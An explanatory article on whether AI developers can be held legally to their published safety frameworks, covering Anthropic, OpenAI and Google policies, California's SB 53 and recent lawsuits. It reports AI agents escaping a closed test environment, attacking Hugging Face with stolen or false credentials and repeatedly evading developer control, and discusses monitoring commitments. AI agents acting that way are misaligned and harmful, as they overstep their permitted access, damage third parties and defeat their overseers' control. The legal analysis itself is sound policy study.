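# Can AI companies be taken to court over their published safety plans?

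## What do AI developers publish about risk, and how could it reach a court?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish plans that set out which dangers they test for, which test results would worry them and what they would do in response. These companies include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google and Meta. The dangers are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that act outside human control. The companies published such plans voluntarily in 2023, but by late 2026 several laws required them, and plaintiffs had begun to quote the companies' own safety statements in lawsuits.

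### The documents

The central document is the frontier AI framework, a company's plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Typically a company explains how it looks for risks, what safeguards it uses, when it would pause, and who inside the company decides. At the core of the framework, the company names a threshold, meaning a level of capability that calls for special care, and the safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches it.

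Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, pairs a threshold with protections. The threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve protections for these models, including classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) at least as robust as its first version, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, and continual attempts by testers to break through.

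A company publishes a system card, which some laws call a transparency report, alongside a particular model. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family, covering the model's capabilities, known limits, safety evaluations and some information on training. The card records what the company did with that model, so an outsider looking for a broken promise would naturally compare it with the framework, which is the company's plan for models in general.

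Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, giving its own judgment on whether the benefits of training and releasing its models justify the risks. The report goes to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake who elect some of the directors. Outside reviewers may also see it. Anthropic removes some passages before publication, such as those on training methods and the organisations it works with. The company also writes a safety roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards and related work. It describes these as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself.

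The prospectus is written for investors. It is part of Form S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the American public. Executives, lawyers and bankers prepare the prospectus, and they have good reason to list whatever could go wrong, because an investor who was warned of a risk will struggle to claim later that the company hid it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that misaligned models at work inside the company might operate outside its intended controls, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity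 to cover a catastrophic incident. It gives these reasons for worry in the same year as a risk report explaining why it thinks it may go ahead.

### From voluntary policy to partial duty

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that went on to publish frameworks. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count twelve companies, but their figure is for those that published or updated a framework during 2025. They wrote in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write some of the practices into law.

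The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must submit a framework that meets set criteria to a regulator, the EU's AI Office.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually known as SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The word "implement" matters for a lawsuit because a company that only had to publish a plan could obey the law and ignore the plan. The governor signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which the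 American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models had hacked another company, it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The change is only partial, as Anthropic's two plans show. In December 2025 the company published a second plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and other regulation, but it still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The plans cover different risks, since the compliance framework deals with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds. A plaintiff who finds a broken promise in the voluntary policy may therefore have to find a matching one in the compliance framework to rely on SB 53.

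### From a published sentence to a judgment

A plaintiff starts with a particular sentence from the version of the policy that was in force when the company acted. Identifying that version takes some care. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The plaintiff then needs to identify conduct that departs from the published sentence. Outsiders can see some departures, such as a missing document. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026) covers the dispute in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. A test that staff skipped or an alarm that nobody watched leaves no public trace, and vague wording makes it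 harder still to say that the company departed from its commitment.

The law must also entitle this plaintiff to sue. Only the government can enforce some statutes, while others let private parties sue. A private party normally also has to show standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute. Two suits from November 2026 show the difference. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they will have to show such a stake. Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. He is suing in the name of the people of California and doesn't need to have lost anything himself.

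Bonta's case grew out of an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were running on experimental OpenAI models in a closed test environment. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

Breaking a published promise is not unlawful in itself, so a plaintiff has to identify a legal rule that makes the conduct wrongful. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also pleads public nuisance, a wrong against the community at large. The fraud allegations include misleading statements about safety and, according to a summary by Vinyas (2026) in *Vinyas's Shortform*, agents that entered other people's systems with stolen or false credentials.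 OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

A defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a valid claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) reports that in the copyright suits of 2023 and 2024, judges dismissed most of the claims against OpenAI, Meta and GitHub at this stage, and that one judge also dismissed an unfair competition claim in July 2024. These dismissals did not end the cases, because a suit can go forward on a single surviving claim.

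If a lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. This may be the most valuable stage in a case about a safety plan, because most of the facts that would prove a company departed from its plan are in the company's files. A state attorney general can start gathering evidence earlier. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 and subpoenaed information at the end of September, weeks before he sued (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Department complains that it received "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit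 during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

At trial, the plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. It helps the plaintiff that the company wrote the documents. The hearsay rule keeps many out-of-court statements from the judge or jury, but it does not cover a party's own statements when they are used against that party, so a company cannot use the rule to exclude its own framework.

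The last step is the remedy. Bonta wants civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, and the surrender of profits from the practices he calls risky. The nonprofits want the court to halt further development, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026), and ask for no money. Many civil suits settle before a court reaches this step, and a settlement can bind a company to a safety measure without any finding that it broke the law.

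### Duty, representation and evidence of knowledge

A safety document can do quite different work in a case, depending on why the plaintiff brings it in.

A published safety plan can be the source of a legal duty. If a statute requires a company to follow its own plan, departing from the plan violates the statute, whether or not anyone read or believed the plan. SB 53 treats frameworks this way and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A contract that incorporates the plan would have a similar effect, but only between its parties.

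A plaintiff can instead treat the document as a representation, meaning a statement to the public, and argue that it was false or misleading. This doesn't require a special AI statute, but the plaintiff must show that the statement misled, or was likely to mislead, the people it addressed. Bonta makes this kind of argument, alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight when it had ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The argument works better against descriptions of present practice than against promises. "We monitor every test" is false if nobody is monitoring, but a company that breaks a promise can reply that it intended to keep the promise when it wrote it.

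The document can also be evidence of what the company knew. A frank, accurate warning is ideal for this purpose, and the document doesn't need to contain a promise or a false statement. The nonprofits base much of their opening on such warnings. Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026, and two days later Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quoted its passage on uninsurable harm in their complaint. Bonta similarly notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, then calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". What a company foresaw matters a great deal in negligence, the law of careless harm.

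These uses give a company's lawyers conflicting incentives. A candid account of the dangers helps defend the company against a claim that it misled people, but it is also evidence that the company understood the dangers and carried on. Softer warnings would leave less of that evidence, although they would make it easier to argue that the company told the public a half-truth. Loose wording in a framework leaves less to enforce as a duty, but it doesn't remove the evidence of what the company knows.

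### The Northgate case

In this invented example, a company called Northgate develops frontier models in California. It promises in its published framework that "Northgate will not release any model above its bioweapons threshold until an outside organisation has tested the model's safeguards."

Northgate's staff evaluate a new model and find that it is above the threshold. They test the safeguards themselves, are satisfied, and release the model. No outside organisation takes part. In its risk report, Northgate describes its internal test of the safeguards but redacts the threshold result, citing national security.

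The two documents show that no outsider tested the safeguards, but not whether the model crossed the threshold, and the promise applies only if it did. A private plaintiff would have to allege that it did without having seen the number. Complaints often allege facts "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but cannot yet prove them, and Bonta does this against OpenAI. A judge may still want some reason to think that the belief is more than a guess. The plaintiff would normally get the number in discovery, but only if the complaint isn't dismissed first. The attorney general could demand it before suing.

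If the law binds Northgate to its framework, the release is a violation whether or not any customer knew of the promise. If a hospital chose the model because it believed outsiders had checked it, that promise becomes a representation. The redacted result, if a court ever sees it, is evidence that Northgate knew what its model could do at release. Who can sue, and for what, also depends on whether anyone is hurt, which the story leaves open.

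## What have developers promised, and is it firm enough to break?

A judge deciding whether a company broke its safety plan will first check the plan's wording for what the company said it would do, under what condition, and who decides whether that condition has been met. In the current plans, companies commit most firmly to procedures, such as publishing a report on time. They keep far more discretion over the decisions that worry outsiders, such as when to stop training a dangerous model.

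### What Anthropic says it will do

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its firmest promises combine "we will" with a date or a number. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it promises an analysis within 30 days, separate from its regular risk reports. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, update its board every quarter on staff reports of possible noncompliance, and hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. A plaintiff with the company's records could prove a breach of most of these promises from dates or a single document.

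The promises about safeguards are looser. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against weapons misuse, but adds that the specifics may change and that it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. The promise still has some content, because the company also says its measures will remain at least as robust over time. Removing its classifiers without replacing them would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

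Anthropic lists its own plan for each threshold beside a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, the recommendation would likely mean security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It could therefore build such a model without the recommended security and still keep its commitments.

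The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are even less binding. Anthropic says it "will strive" to avoid lowering a goal simply because the company cannot reach it, so a plaintiff would have to prove both that the company lowered a goal and why.

A clause in Anthropic's policy permits many departures from what its risk reports describe. Suppose Anthropic writes in a report that software monitors all of its internal AI agents, then switches the monitoring off for a month. Under section 3.2, the company must either keep doing what the report describes or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later risk report, which might be months away. Switching off the monitoring would not breach the clause, but failing to disclose a noteworthy lapse would. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but this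 does not cover temporary changes.

Many duties also begin only when Anthropic itself "determines" or "concludes" something, so an outsider's belief that a model has crossed a threshold usually isn't enough to trigger them. The plaintiff would need internal records to show that the company had reached that conclusion, or had avoided reaching it in bad faith.

Finally, Anthropic can change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, but it need not give advance notice. Before July, for example, Anthropic had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. The July amendment replaced those staff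 with the group of at least 200. An amendment does not excuse an earlier breach, but a company that expects to break its policy can amend it first.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's older policy made a simpler promise. The October 2024 version retained the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The meaning of "adequate" was open to dispute, but the commitment did not depend on what anyone else was doing.

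Anthropic replaced that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It cited a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

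The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may only send its customers to a less careful one. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none has promised to stop first. Stelling and colleagues have a similar worry, that frameworks which measure risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

A narrower duty to delay remains in an appendix. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a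 significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to delay until it matches their level of risk reduction. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. A plaintiff would have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors, which is much harder than proving that it trained a model without a safeguard.

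Anthropic had already loosened the policy in smaller ways. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of them are good, but a reader who relied on the 2023 text would have been relying on promises that the company no longer makes.

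### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability creates a kind of threat that has no ready precedent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without extra protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model at one of these levels needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

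| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a threshold | Follows its own planned protections and treats stricter standards as recommendations | Holds back a High model until safeguards suffice; at Critical, also halts development until it has specified safeguards | Holds back wider external release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| If rivals are less careful | Owes no delay unless one of two situations involving rivals applies | May lower its safeguards, on conditions | May count rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to accept a risk |
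| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust if the case rests heavily on rivals | Company leadership, which may reject its safety advisers' recommendation | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Changes to the plan | Board approves after consulting the trust | Expected to update before any model became Critical | Reviews at least once a year |

OpenAI's exception for rivals is the most precise of the three. The company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the other developer. Relaxing them without a public announcement would clearly be a breach.

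Google's text gives a plaintiff less to enforce. It recommends a security level for each threshold, but also lets Google proceed if the company "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. The firmest promise is that Google will not release a model that has reached a threshold until someone inside the company has accepted the risk, except in low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A plaintiff could win on that promise if nobody made the decision, but would have little to argue if somebody made it badly. Google has also revised the text regularly. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

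OpenAI's wording has a similar weakness wherever it promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level looks like an exception, because a court could tell whether development had stopped.

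### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

That instruction was first tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

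OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were already good enough for release.

A plaintiff could argue that slowing down falls short of halting, and that OpenAI kept training throughout. OpenAI could reply, first, that the duty to halt applies only once a model has reached the threshold, which the framework leaves to the company's "holistic judgment". If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach the threshold, it requires additional safeguards during development but does not mention a halt. Second, the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. By the time it designated Astra, it had named two requirements, which were to stop malicious users robustly and to detect and contain the model's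 own unauthorised actions quickly.

Those requirements sound more like aims than a standard, since a reader cannot tell what result would fail them. But the framework sets no level of detail for the specification and does not require OpenAI to publish it. On the wording alone, OpenAI probably has the stronger argument. The threshold still seems to have affected what the company did, because OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools once it suspected Critical capability.

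OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document by 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, so the delay alone gives a plaintiff nothing to enforce.

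### Why the companies keep a second document

Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework so that its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, can stay focused on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the voluntary policy and handles the statutory definitions elsewhere. It says on its transparency page that the policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

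OpenAI (2026) made the same division in May, with a clear difference in definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's SB 53 and the European code of practice, includes the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

The division also affects what a plaintiff can enforce. OpenAI's compliance document defines its top tier of cyber capability in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but its mitigations section does not require the company to halt development. In that document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. OpenAI therefore put its most concrete promise in the voluntary document and a more flexible one in the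 document it offers as its legally required framework. A plaintiff might reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices. Whatever the companies intended, the arrangement lets them revise an ambitious voluntary promise without changing the plan that a regulator enforces.

### How the promises score

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure the strength of the companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks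 are not simply the result of an impossible standard.

No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A plaintiff cannot easily show that a company accepted too much risk if the company never stated a limit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments.

The scores cover only the documents, so a company with a weak document may still have good practices. They are also somewhat out of date, since the researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite, and left out the company's compliance framework. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which helped write the third-placed framework, G42's.

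They also found a promise firm enough to break. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, from August 2025, left out the specific thresholds.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on whether they kept eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen of them made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights,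 the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its commitment, not that the company broke it. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements quiet. Wang and colleagues also had to decide for themselves much of what would count as fulfilling the commitments, because the commitments did not say. One of their indicators is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. A judge would have the same difficulty with that promise, but could not resolve it by writing a scoring guide, as the researchers did.

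### Why a published plan is rarely a contract

Even a clear promise is not automatically a contract. American courts generally look for an offer, acceptance and consideration, which means each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. A company addresses its safety framework to the public, and nobody pays for it or agrees to do anything in return. A reader who sued would have trouble explaining why the company owed the promise to him in particular.

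A public announcement can occasionally become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1893, a manufacturer advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its device as directed and still caught influenza. The court made it pay a customer who had done so. The manufacturer had specified both the reward and what a customer had to do to earn it, whereas a safety framework specifies neither.

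Policies on company websites are a closer comparison. Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to the US government after the attacks of September 2001, although its website had assured customers of their privacy. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim, partly because they had not alleged that they read the policy before giving the airline their information. Most chatbot users have presumably never read the developer's safety framework either.

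Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even when there was no bargain. In California the plaintiff must show a clear promise, reliance on it that was reasonable and foreseeable, and a resulting loss. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes alleged that a Yahoo executive told her by telephone that the company would take care of fake profiles her former boyfriend had posted of her. The federal appeals court for California and other western states allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise, but said that a general policy of monitoring content would not be enough. A safety framework looks much more like a general policy than like the promise Barnes described.

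Reliance is a further obstacle. Relying on a sentence from 2024 is hard to call reasonable when the company said in the same document that it would keep revising the plan.

Employees may have the best claim. Anthropic promises staff protection from retaliation if they report possible noncompliance. An employee who files a report because of that promise and then loses her job is an identifiable person who did what the company invited her to do. California courts can also treat an employer's personnel policies as part of the employment contract, although the employer keeps some power to change them. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's supreme court let a company end a job-security policy that had been in force for a reasonable time, as long as the company gave reasonable notice and left vested benefits alone.

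A customer with bargaining power can solve the problem in advance. The hospital in the Northgate example could insist on a term in its purchase agreement requiring Northgate to follow its framework as published on the date of signing. The hospital could then enforce the promise, and Northgate could not escape it by amending the website. Standard online terms, by contrast, tend to state that they are the entire agreement and disclaim most assurances about the product. Even a customer who won in court would usually recover only its own losses, which may have little to do with the danger to the public.

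When Musk sued OpenAI, he had much stronger ties to the company's promise than an ordinary reader has. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In February 2024 he sued in a California court for breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other claims, arguing that a "founding agreement" bound OpenAI to develop AI for humanity's benefit rather than for profit. He had no single signed contract and relied on emails and OpenAI's founding documents. He withdrew that suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court in August.

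In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's change of corporate structure while the case was pending. She considered it debatable whether the emails amounted to a contract or a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donated money for the purpose the donor intended. By the trial in spring 2026, Musk was relying on the trust theory rather than contract. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding.

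The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding. It does show that a plaintiff can lose by waiting too long to sue. That risk is greater with safety plans because companies revise them in public, and a plaintiff who sues years after a company announced it was dropping a commitment will find it hard to claim they did not know.

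## Which laws turn a published safety plan into a duty, and who enforces them?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, a duty that contract law usually cannot create. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's own duties have applied since August 2025. Only public authorities can seek fines under these laws. By early December 2026, California had announced no fines under SB 53, although it had sued OpenAI under older laws.

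### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The enacted text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies developers by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

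The act requires only large developers to have a framework, but every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that broke these rules would face no fine under the act.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

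- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A bank hack in which a criminal gang directed a model through every step would apparently fall outside this list, no matter how much the gang stole. The definition also limits what the state can enforce, because the act defines a framework as a company's protocols for catastrophic risk. A company that made a promise about some other danger in the same document could argue that the promise was not part of its framework.

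### The duty to publish a framework and comply with it

A large developer must write, implement, publish and "comply with" its framework. It must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, and the risks of using models internally. It must also explain how it makes sure staff carry out the plan.

The legislature left almost all the substance to the company. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds, but the act does not set any. A developer could write that it uses outside testers "where appropriate", never find it appropriate, and have a good argument that it complied. The duty is therefore only as strict as the company's own wording, much of which is loose.

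Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days after a material modification to publish the new version with a justification. On one reading, a company could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public a month later. The attorney general could reply that the act requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old version binds it until it publishes the new one. The text is ambiguous, and no court has ruled on the question.

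Outsiders can best check compliance when a company releases a model. By then, a large developer must have published summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these summaries in a system card. It may redact passages for reasons such as trade secrecy or national security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

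The public learns much less about models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries, so a watchdog group cannot request them and compare them with the developer's framework.

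### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. The ban extends beyond the documents that the act requires, so a company could violate it in a blog post, an interview or a prospectus.

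The act excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that it monitors all of its agents. Its executives sincerely believe this, but the monitoring software has been off for weeks, and anyone could have found out by opening a dashboard. The executives acted in good faith, but the state could argue that the statement was unreasonable.

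The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply, though a court might set a lower fine because the mistake was honest. If the wording is unclear, the company would do better to argue that the framework never required the test than to argue that it made an innocent mistake.

### Fines and other remedies

The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need a framework. The act has no rule for counting violations. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on the market for 100 days, the state might count one violation or try to count 100.

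Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The penalty section doesn't mention court orders, so an attorney general who wanted a judge to stop a release would probably also need to rely on another law. The act allows this because, under a clause at its end, the new duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." Someone injured by a model can therefore still sue for negligence. It is less clear whether private groups can base a suit under the Unfair Competition Law on an SB 53 violation, and courts have not yet decided.

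The attorney general also needs staff who can understand the evidence. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, report that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws.

### Employees who report violations

Employees are often the only people who could tell the attorney general about a skipped test. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

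These employees can sue, unlike everyone else who might want to enforce the act. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to, say, her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That is a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees if she wins.

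Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes one, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company need not share it with that director. These records could later help the state show when senior people learned of a problem.

The act does not list journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report, and a software engineer with no safety duties may not count as a covered employee. An engineer who is not covered would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which the act leaves in place.

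### What the legislature took out

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing critical harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Early drafts of SB 53 kept the outside audits and allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a repeated and knowing violation that created a serious danger. The California Legislature records a major rewrite on 5 September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The enacted law has no audit requirement and limits the fine to $1 million, though some summaries still give the $10 million figure.

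Losing the audits probably weakens enforcement more than lowering the fine does. An auditor would have checked every year whether each company had followed its framework, and the attorney general could have started from the auditor's findings. Without audits, he has to wait for a visible lapse, an employee's report or an accident. In the act's findings, the legislature still says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section of the act requires them to do so.

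### Northgate under SB 53

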